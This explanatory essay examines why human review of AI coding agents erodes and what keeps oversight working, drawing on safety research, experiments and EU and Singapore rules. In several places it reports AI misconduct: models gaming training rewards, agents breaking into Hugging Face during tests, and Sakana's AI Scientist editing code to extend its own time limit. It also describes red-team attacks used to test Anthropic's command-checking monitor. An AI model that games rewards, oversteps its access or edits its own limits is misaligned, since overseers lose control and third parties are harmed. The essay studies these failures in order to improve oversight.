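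Better detection can create more alerts than people can assess. A model trains on large numbers of automated tasks, and some contain faults that let it earn a reward by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Its software flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

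Companies install alarms to cope with a shortage of review capacity, but the same shortage limits how many alarms they can investigate. Requiring a pause for every unresolved alarm would stop work constantly, so managers would have strong reasons to relax the rule. OpenAI's 30-minute limit will have the same problem unless its monitors raise few enough alarms for people to investigate.

In April, Anthropic dealt with the overload by freezing changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only after repairing them. In February, it had discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. Both times, the company stopped after a warning, even though this delayed its work. These accounts come from Anthropic, and neither stop removed every flawed task.

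The stop on 23 July was even faster. The records had existed for months, but the reviewers now had a specific question, and OpenAI's disclosure had shown why the answer mattered. They did not have to judge from an ambiguous alert whether internet access during a test was serious. A company could prepare its staff similarly by deciding in advance which signals require a stop and showing them examples from other companies' incidents.

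### When a warning has to leave the company

The organisations under attack could also have acted if they had known. Hugging Face discovered its break-in itself and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic told them on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents but up to three months after the attacks. Until then, they had no reason to replace stolen passwords or check for further damage.

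Regulators may hear even less. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once they have placed the model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack, so the duty may not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it is unclear whether its smaller role would have required a report.

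## The sociotechnical explanation and its rivals

OpenAI had monitoring software, on-call staff and responders who could take services offline, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. One person's carelessness would not explain this well.

A sociotechnical explanation treats people, tasks, rules, incentives and technology as one system whose parts shape each other, and oversight as something the whole system does well or badly. On this view, a company cannot secure oversight just by adding a person. In the invoice example, an extra reviewer would read the same incomplete description of the fault, see the same passing tests and face the same deadline, so they would probably miss the payment reminders too.

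### Two ways of working the same coal

Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed the idea in British coal mines after the Second World War. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that miners were leaving the newly nationalised industry, absenteeism averaged 20%, and productivity had not kept up with mechanisation. Small groups of miners had once handled the whole cycle of work themselves. The new machines brought much longer coal faces, where managers gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the work.

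Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the effects in a 1951 article. *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast, presents the article as a study of how new technology broke up the miners' social structure. Trist and Bamforth had also visited a Yorkshire seam where miners had gone back to working in groups while using modern equipment, which suggested that the machines did not determine how people worked. The regional coal board stopped that research and objected to them mentioning the seam in print.

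*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, later compared two coal faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology and similar geology. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each responsible for a single task and paid separately. On the other, 41 men formed one group, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts.

| Measure | 14 separate groups | One group |
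|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed for any reason | 20% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Weeks worked before losing a production cycle | 12 | At least 65 |
| Items to settle when working out pay | 170 | 7 |

On the divided face, men spent a quarter of their time on extra work that one group created for another. The men who shovelled coal, for example, set roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move them. Management paid for the extra work, so nobody had much reason to prevent it. Supervisors there spent almost all their time on breakdowns and pay, apart from legally required duties such as testing for gas. Supervisors on the shared face had more time for safety and planning. An extra supervisor on the divided face would have had the same disputes to settle.

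These figures come from one pair of coal faces, and Trist and colleagues claim only that the figures show the direction of the effect, not its size. Technology can also limit the choice of how to organise work. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' groups kept their autonomy through new machinery and pay systems but lost it under full automation with surveillance.

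### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways people do not expect, which Perrow called interactive complexity, and events follow one another too quickly for people to step in, which he called tight coupling. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

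Three Mile Island was his main example. Besides the stuck relief valve and the misleading light, maintenance staff had left valves closed on a backup water supply, and operators took eight minutes to discover this. Operators could have handled any one of these problems, but together they made the state of the reactor very hard to understand.

The PocketOS deletion had both properties, because a token for managing web domains could also delete live data, and the deletion took only seconds. Railway loosened the coupling by extending its delay on deletions to those made by programs.

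Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would solve the problem, because each adds parts that can interact in new ways. But according to Kroll and colleagues, research on "high-reliability organisations" shows that organisations can sometimes sustain strong safety performance with unreliable components if they actively manage the weaknesses. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for predicting where trouble is likely than for proving that it can't be prevented.

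### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a program, has to keep a process within safe limits. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works. These requirements resemble Passi and Singh's four conditions, but Leveson applies them at every level. A reviewer controls an agent's changes, managers control the reviewer's workload and training, and regulators set limits for the company.

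In Leveson's model, an accident can happen because a controller fails to act, takes a harmful action, or acts at the wrong time. The reviewer who approves the invoice change takes a harmful action because their mental model of the billing system leaves out the reminders. The tests, the agent and the reviewer may all have done what the company specified. Leveson would therefore also ask who was supposed to keep the reviewer's knowledge up to date.

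Her best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Earlier machines had physical devices that blocked a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software, which had faults. Operators saw frequent, obscure error messages, most of them harmless, and could dismiss many with a single key. Even a more attentive operator would have seen a message that did not explain the danger. Kroll and colleagues attribute the dismissal of early incidents to overconfidence in the design and to poor risk assessment by operators and regulators.

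### Judging a tool without its users

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, applied similar reasoning to machine learning. Programmers routinely use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers make an "abstraction error" when they call a model fair on this basis, because fairness belongs to the court or employer that uses the model. They identify five traps:

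- **Framing:** leaving out part of the system that affects the result.
- **Portability:** moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- **Formalism:** reducing a disputed idea such as fairness to a formula.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best answer must be a technical one.

Their example of framing is software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose it recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges reject a tenth of those recommendations for one group and a fifth for the other, and detain everyone else, they release 54% of the first group and 48% of the second. The court then treats the groups unequally even though the software recommended release at the same rate for both.

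A company makes the same error if it tests an agent and its reviewers separately and assumes they will perform as well together. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who used the better AI were right less often than the AI would have been alone, so the AI's accuracy was not enough to predict the combined result.

### Six lessons from earlier disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating organisational mistakes that safety researchers have documented for decades. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which Ralph Nader rejected the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on drivers.

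Kroll and colleagues drew on original records and later research about well-known disasters, grouped the recurring organisational errors, and selected those most relevant to AI. They illustrated each error with cases where research had found that it contributed to a failure. They do not claim the list is complete.

| Unlearned lesson | Example from a past failure | Counterpart in AI development |
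|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies release trial versions that others rely on as infrastructure |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
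| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters take the place of managing the whole system |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Uber's crash in Tempe | A "human in the loop" takes on the liability |

Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing an assumption in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss tied to rising rates, which set off the run that destroyed it.

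The OpenAI executives' decision to put a release date ahead of fixing missing monitoring fits the lessons about incentives and rushing. But Kroll and colleagues drew their list from failures, without comparing the organisations involved with similar ones that avoided disaster. Their AI examples are also mostly general practices rather than investigated accidents. Chernobyl is a debatable example of safe components, since the reactor's control rods worked as designed but had a dangerous design that could briefly raise the reactor's power as they went in.

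### How the three failures can feed each other

The sociotechnical view suggests that unclear ownership, poor training and declining review can reinforce one another. If nobody owns an agent, nobody asks for money to train its reviewers. Untrained reviewers find few errors, and managers take the low number as a sign of success. They then cut review, so reviewers find even fewer errors.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month and 20 contain a fault. Trained reviewers who catch 80% of faults find 16 and miss four. After training lapses, they catch 40%, so they find eight and miss 12. A manager sees that reported faults have halved, concludes that the agent has improved, and has reviewers check only half the changes. They now find four and miss 16, so four times as many faults reach customers as before training lapsed, even though the manager's report shows fewer.

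| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No named owner, so no training | Conjectured | Arguments about unclear roles, and a partial case from a textile mill |
| Untrained reviewers find fewer errors | Measured, but not with agents | Students using a life-support aid |
| Few found errors look like success | Illustrated by a case | Managers' view of the divided coal face |
| Success justifies less review | Illustrated by a case | Boeing's argument to regulators |

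The link between ownership and training has the weakest support. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue from earlier research that poorly defined roles encourage passive monitoring and complacency, but they do not measure the effect or connect it to training. Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, where groups of workers took joint charge of looms in the 1950s, offers partial support. Trist reports that in the non-automatic weaving sheds, training lapsed, new middle managers knew little about the method, senior managers became preoccupied with marketing and diversification, and workers gradually returned to the old system. He does not say that the change of managers caused the lapse in training, and the automatic sheds kept the new method.

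The evidence on training is stronger. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail during practice were much less likely to miss its first silent failure than those who had only received a warning. That advantage had almost disappeared by the second silent failure, so training may matter less once reviewers discover a mistake for themselves.

Managers can mistake poor performance for success, as they did at the coal face. They called the divided face "very normal and well established", although it was producing well below its potential, and at first they did not believe that how the work was organised was to blame. Boeing went further when it presented a subsystem's past success to regulators as evidence of safety.

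None of these cases includes all four links. The loop can also break if customers quickly notice the faults that reviewers miss, because the manager then hears about them anyway. It is most likely to continue when faults stay hidden for months, as the missing payment reminders could.

### Is limited attention the main cause?

A rival explanation is that people cannot stay alert to rare failures, however their employer organises the work. Its strongest evidence comes from tasks where organisational factors play little part. In Wolfe's visual search experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and most remedies did not help. Most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session.

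Kroll and colleagues accept part of this explanation. Citing Bainbridge, they write that people are generally ineffective backups for automation, because they become complacent and lose track of what is happening when they are not in active control. The two explanations therefore differ mainly on how much a different arrangement can help.

Some experiments show that changing working conditions can help considerably. People in the flight simulator were better at catching failures when they had no other task, and expecting individual feedback prevented loafing in Cymek's experiment. Neither change required more attentive people. But the experiments lasted hours, and a reviewer does the job for years, so the improvement might not last.

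When people approve one similar-looking command after another, attention explains the erosion of oversight better than the sociotechnical account does. Removing most of the prompts would probably help more than adding an owner or a training course. A sociotechnical theorist could correctly reply that managers chose to use so many prompts, but this would credit the theory with identifying a problem that research on attention had already found.

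### Will better agents solve the problem?

The other rival explanation is that oversight fails because agents are unreliable, so better models will fix the problem. If errors become rare enough, fewer get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them, as Wolfe's miss rates imply. Anthropic's staff also intervened less as Claude Code's success rate rose, although Claude itself judged what counted as a success.

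The Hugging Face attack further supports this explanation, because the agents' own persistence helped cause it. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety methods need reinventing. They are largely right about deadlines and unclear responsibility, but an agent, unlike a valve, can search for a way around a safeguard. Training agents not to do so would remove a danger that a new reporting line would not.

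But companies can use a better agent's reliability to justify giving it more work. If the fault rate falls from 2% of changes to 1% but the agent makes three times as many changes, total faults rise by half. Managers can also give it harder tasks or broader permissions. A better model also wouldn't have corrected the excessive permissions that Amazon blamed for its December outage.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

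A company could compare the three explanations by planting harmless faults in its agents' changes and counting how many of them reviewers catch. It would randomly assign some teams to a new arrangement with a named owner for each agent, practice on known failures, a limit on workload and feedback on missed faults. The other teams would continue as before. Half the teams in each group would receive a more reliable model. Every team would need the same rate of planted faults, because people detect common faults more easily than rare ones.

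| Result after a year | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Reviewers under the new arrangement still catch more faults | Sociotechnical |
| Reviewers improve at first, then return to the old level while the arrangement stays in place | Limited attention |
| The better model cuts total harm under both arrangements, even after managers give it more work | Unreliable agents |

More than one result could occur, in which case each explanation would account for part of the problem. The company would need about 100 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 40% and 60% of them. In practice it would need more, because each reviewer would see several faults, but a large company could still manage this.

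### Explaining accidents and predicting them

Critics say that sociotechnical accounts can explain any accident afterwards but predict few, a criticism that also applies to Rasmussen and Vaughan. Kroll and colleagues themselves write that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely within the information technology sector". If so, finding them at a company does little to predict whether it will have the next accident. Some sociotechnical researchers accept part of the criticism and have called for methods that identify risks in advance.

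One reply is that the theory can predict dangerous conditions even when it cannot predict the date of an accident. In Leveson's approach, engineers look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, so they can remove them beforehand. An agent with a token that can delete live data is a hazard whether or not it ever uses the token. Engineers can check for such tokens without forecasting which agent will cause the next accident.

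The coal researchers also tested their theory without relying on a disaster. They reasoned that if shared work was better than divided work, a team that shared its work fully should outperform one that shared it only in part. Trist and colleagues compared two such teams, which worked adjacent panels of coal with the same equipment. The team that shared fully, whose members moved freely between tasks, consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the workload rose, one-day absences doubled in the other team but did not clearly change in the team that shared fully. The test covered only two teams and measured output and absence, not oversight, but its result could have contradicted the theory.

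A company could test for the feedback loop with agents in a similar way. If its reviewers are reporting fewer faults, it could plant some and see how many they catch. If they catch as large a share as before, the agent has probably improved and the loop is not operating there. If they catch a smaller share, the falling count partly reflects weaker review and is not a good reason to cut review further.

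## What keeps oversight working

Planting faults can show a company that its reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes, but the company must then decide what to change. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, including enforced breaks and questions a reviewer must answer before giving approval, and recommend combining several. They drew the list from earlier research on people and automation and did not test the measures on teams that oversee agents. Some of the best evidence comes from airports and cockpits.

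### An owner who can stop the agent

One remedy for unclear responsibility is an owner with the power to stop the agent. In the invoice example, the owner could hold the release and block the agent from the billing system until someone had repaired the reminders. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people who get the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They also want deployers to secure independent review of incidents and access to the records. An owner may need both when another company holds the agent's logs.

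The evidence for naming an owner is indirect. People in Cymek's experiment kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their own monitoring, but the experiment didn't test whether people who have the power to stop a system use that power well.

A company can run a drill to test whether an agent's owner can stop it. The owner stops the agent during normal work while a colleague times the shutdown and looks for copies, scheduled jobs and access keys that still work. OpenAI had reported shutting down a whole family of models by a certain date, but it found a version of its research model from that family running six days after that date. A drill might have exposed the problem earlier, though it would have interrupted some work.

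Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A billing manager who answers for the agent's results usually wants its output, so they have a reason to let it run. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the people who oversee an agent not benefit when its work is approved. One compromise is to let an engineer from outside the team also stop the agent, and to require both the manager and the engineer to agree before it restarts. The company would then have to accept some unnecessary stops.

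### One owner for a batch, with a sample

When agents submit more changes than people can read, a company can make one person responsible for a week's changes as a batch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a related approach: the agent finishes a logical unit of work, and a person reviews all of it together. This could help with the payment reminders, because someone who sees every change to customers' addresses together may notice that none of them changes the reminder code.

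The owner reads all the riskiest changes and a random sample of the rest. Suppose agents submit 200 routine changes in a week and the owner checks 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds no faults. If the owner would have spotted any fault in the sample, they can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 200 changes are faulty, though all eight could be among the 140 that nobody read. If the owner spots only 80% of faults, that limit rises to ten.

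Batch ownership addresses ritual review because the company gets 60 real inspections instead of 200 hurried approvals. The case for it rests on the mathematics of sampling, since none of the code review studies described so far tested it with agents. It suits changes that are easy to reverse but offers little protection against rare disasters such as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, which a small sample would probably have missed.

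### Planted errors

Airports have long used planted errors to measure whether people are checking. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Real threats are so rare that managers could hardly measure detection without the fake ones.

In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on blocks of simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in the first three blocks. In the fourth, half did, and the officers received feedback. In the last block, the rate returned to 5% or less. Officers found a larger share of the threats when threats were common, and they did better in the last block than in the first three. Practice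 may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that planted errors can improve attention as well as measure it.

The tests can also deteriorate. *Aviation Security* (US Government Accountability Office, 2016) reported that the TSA's data from projected threats were incomplete. In another TSA programme, role players carried banned items through checkpoints. The report found that this programme had probably overstated officers' performance, because an outside contractor's tests gave worse results. A company that plants errors in agents' work should therefore have someone outside the review team run at least some of the tests.

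In the invoice pipeline, a tester could plant a fault by removing the reminder update from a copy of an agent's change, then send the copy to a reviewer as usual, with its release blocked. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, and find 21 real faults over the same period. The company can then estimate that there were about 30 real faults and that reviewers missed nine. This estimate holds only if planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Twenty planted faults are also too few to rank reviewers, because catching 14 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%.

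Reviewers may resent the tests, with some reason. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. Reviewers whose pay depended on finding planted tests might learn to recognise them and ignore everything else.

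In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney proposes sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. That protects reviewers, but Cymek's experiment suggests that people also need to know how they did individually. A company could do both by telling each reviewer their own result privately and sharing only the team's result with everyone. Coney would also ask reviewers how confident they are in their checks. High confidence and many missed errors would together suggest complacency.

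### Rotation and practice without AI

Rotation moves a reviewer to other work before their attention fades. European aviation security rules normally limit X-ray screeners to about 20 minutes of viewing images without a break. Code review is a different task, so the same interval may not suit it. Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes and occasionally bringing in outside specialists, who haven't grown used to the system.

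Newcomers also know less about the system. A reviewer who has never worked on billing would need more than 30 minutes to verify the invoice change and might not know that reminders run on separate code. Rotation therefore works best among people who already know the system. It also needs a permanent owner, because otherwise nobody will notice when the agent makes a mistake in March and repeats it in June.

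Some direct experimental evidence supports having overseers do the work by hand from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor automated engine gauges in a flight simulator while they did other tasks. All the groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes, and after the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it shows that manual work can restore attention but doesn't show whether it preserves a skill for years.

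Which skill people practise also matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. For a code reviewer, the equivalent of the skills they struggled with is knowing how the billing system fits together. Typing a small fix by hand every week would do little to maintain that knowledge, while tracing a fault through the invoice and reminder code might do more.

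Half a day of such work every two weeks would take 5% of a developer's time. The company would see the lost output immediately, but any benefit would appear only when an agent made a mistake that the developer could still recognise.

### Limits on what agents submit

A limit on output addresses overload by stopping agents from submitting more work than people can verify. The flight simulator studies give this some support, because people caught failures well when monitoring was their only task, but the studies did not test limits on agents.

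If a company limits only the number of changes, the changes may get bigger. Twelve large pull requests can take longer to verify than 40 small ones, so a limit based on estimated hours of review would be harder to evade. If the limit is 12 ordinary changes a day, each needing half an hour of review, a change that needs two hours should count as four.

Software outside the agent's control has to enforce any limits on the agent. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's test of the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

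Managers can undo a limit on agents more easily than an agent can. American Banker reports a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safeguards. The most common answers were deference to algorithms (34%) and misaligned incentives (27%). These are opinions, but they fit the experience of the software firm that set out to double its merged changes, because a limit on agents would have conflicted with that target from the start. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend replacing targets that reward volume with rewards for good oversight.

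### Evidence before wider permissions

Under staged autonomy, an agent gains permissions in steps. It might first propose changes, then make them in a test copy of the system, then release reversible changes by itself. The company decides beforehand how much evidence each step requires. This guards against managers relaxing a rule merely because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a company wants to let the invoice agent release small changes without review, and people have verified 300 independent runs without finding a failure. If the agent failed in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

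| Clean runs | Failure rate, with 95% confidence | Working days to verify them at 12 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | 2.5 |
| 300 | Below about 1% | 25 |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | 250 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% | 2,500 |

The reviewer in the earlier example used Laplace's rule to decide when to stop checking. After 300 clean runs, that rule gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.3%. This is a best guess, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. A company that is about to remove a safeguard should plan for the higher figure.

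Even that figure holds only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 tasks repeated ten times each, they might provide little more evidence than 30 runs, which would only rule out failure rates above about 10%. The tasks also have to resemble the agent's future work, and the people checking the results have to notice failures. If they notice only half, the 300 runs only rule out failure rates above about 2%.

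Managers can also mislead themselves by restarting the count after every failure. An agent that fails in 1% of runs would still produce 300 clean runs in a row after about 1,900 runs on average. The company should count every run. With one failure, it would need about 470 runs in total, rather than 300, to support the same 1% limit.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. An agent that releases 40 changes a day and fails in 1% of them would release two faulty changes in a five-day week. The company could accept that only if the changes were easy to reverse. Backups, delayed deletion and narrow access keys are better protection than a long record of success when an agent has the most dangerous permissions.

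Verifying 300 runs at 30 minutes each takes 150 hours. The company would have to repeat at least part of that work whenever the developer replaced the underlying model.

### Automated checks in place of routine approvals

Software doesn't tire of approving routine actions as people do, which is the argument for Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code. The check blocked most of the dangerous commands in a set that 1,053 paid testers had largely approved. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and organisations can add rules for actions that the check must never allow, even if a user asks for them. After its December outage, Amazon instead made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The two policies are compatible because a second person can carefully review a few risky changes but not hundreds of harmless commands.

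The check makes mistakes, and changing it can introduce new ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones the check missed. Anthropic then gave the check more information about the systems it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised check caught about half of those the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

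That was a good trade overall, but someone had to make that judgement. Anthropic is responsible for how the check works, but the decision to rely on it belongs to each deployer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would email the administrators of large organisations before making the check their default. If an administrator ignored the email, software would take over routine approvals without anyone in the organisation having decided that it should.

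Someone at the deployer therefore has to be responsible for the check's errors. This person would sample the actions it allowed, retest it on a set of known dangerous commands after each update and have the power to restore manual approval. They would also review the actions it blocked, because many mistaken blocks would give developers a reason to turn it off. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and does not slow legitimate work, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

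### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act turns some of these measures into legal duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026. The three articles that deal most directly with oversight use "provider" to mean a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
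|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate it for them | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

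The 2027 date covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The 2028 date covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The original date for the listed uses was August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another extension if the standards are late again.

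Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains. Since July, they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. EU legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The duty still covers organisations of every size and extends to contractors, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) concludes that, in practice, companies have to document their training but not certify each person's competence.

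The law therefore lets a company choose its own training, and very different courses could count as support for AI literacy. Practice on an agent's known failures would probably qualify, but so might a prompting course like the one that didn't help BCG's consultants notice GPT-4's mistake.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a low standard, because people can know that a system may fail and still follow its wrong advice, as some of the students in Bahner's experiments did.

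Providers also control only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and whether anyone gets into trouble for slowing the work down.

Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Such an overseer comes close to the owner that Passi and Singh recommend. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no limit on workload and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

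For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. Separate checks matter because people tend to put less effort into a check they share. Having two people each record a verdict before seeing the other's would provide more protection than having one person check the match and another countersign.

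Most coding agents fall outside Articles 14 and 26, because fixing a company's invoices isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act. An agent that screened job applicants probably would be covered. However, the high-risk rules generally exempt systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety laws give equivalent protection.

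### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This voluntary framework covers four areas: limiting an agent's risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

An organisation limits risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks for the agent and restricting its tools and access. It makes people accountable by dividing responsibilities among its own staff and outside suppliers and deciding which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. The framework also warns about automation bias. It recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works.

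That last recommendation addresses the erosion of oversight more directly than anything in Articles 4, 14 or 26, because an organisation can meet a duty to appoint a competent person on the first day and never check again. Planting errors would be one way to carry out the audit. But Singapore's framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and companies under the most pressure to produce are probably the least likely to adopt a voluntary audit.

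### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

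Green first reviews evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and often can't tell the two apart. He then argues that the policies nonetheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and after a mistake, the agency and the software's vendor can blame that official. The policies give the public a false sense of security and create the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

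Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it through a democratic process. If people couldn't oversee the system adequately, the agency might have to give it up. Green's argument therefore doesn't support a company that keeps a risky agent but removes its reviewers because they were ineffective.

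One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that people may be unable to oversee some systems. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so its success must be established case by case. The experiments on feedback and manual control support them, since similar people caught more failures when researchers changed the conditions. But those gains came in laboratories, and a policy based on them without further testing would be open to Green's criticism.

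In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue instead that people have other roles in automated decisions besides correcting errors. A person may explain a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or treat those affected with dignity. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to speak to an official even if the official is no more accurate than the software. They say lawmakers should therefore specify which role the person is meant to fill and design the rest of the system to make it possible. This argument doesn't help much with the invoice agent, whose reviewer is there almost entirely to catch mistakes.

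Johann Laux, who also co-wrote the analysis of automation bias, argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for institutions that treat overseers as fallible. He draws on the ways democracies limit officials' power, such as fixed terms, collective decisions and the duty to give reasons. Like Green, he focuses on institutions, but he keeps human overseers within them. His approach would cost more than a single reviewer, and group decisions can suffer from the diffusion of responsibility that Cymek measured.

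Green wrote about governments. People affected by a government algorithm often cannot go elsewhere and may not be able to undo its decision. A company that can reverse a faulty invoice change within minutes has less need for public approval. Green's demand for evidence still applies, so a company that tells customers a person reviews its agent's work should be able to show how many faults, planted as a test, that person catches.
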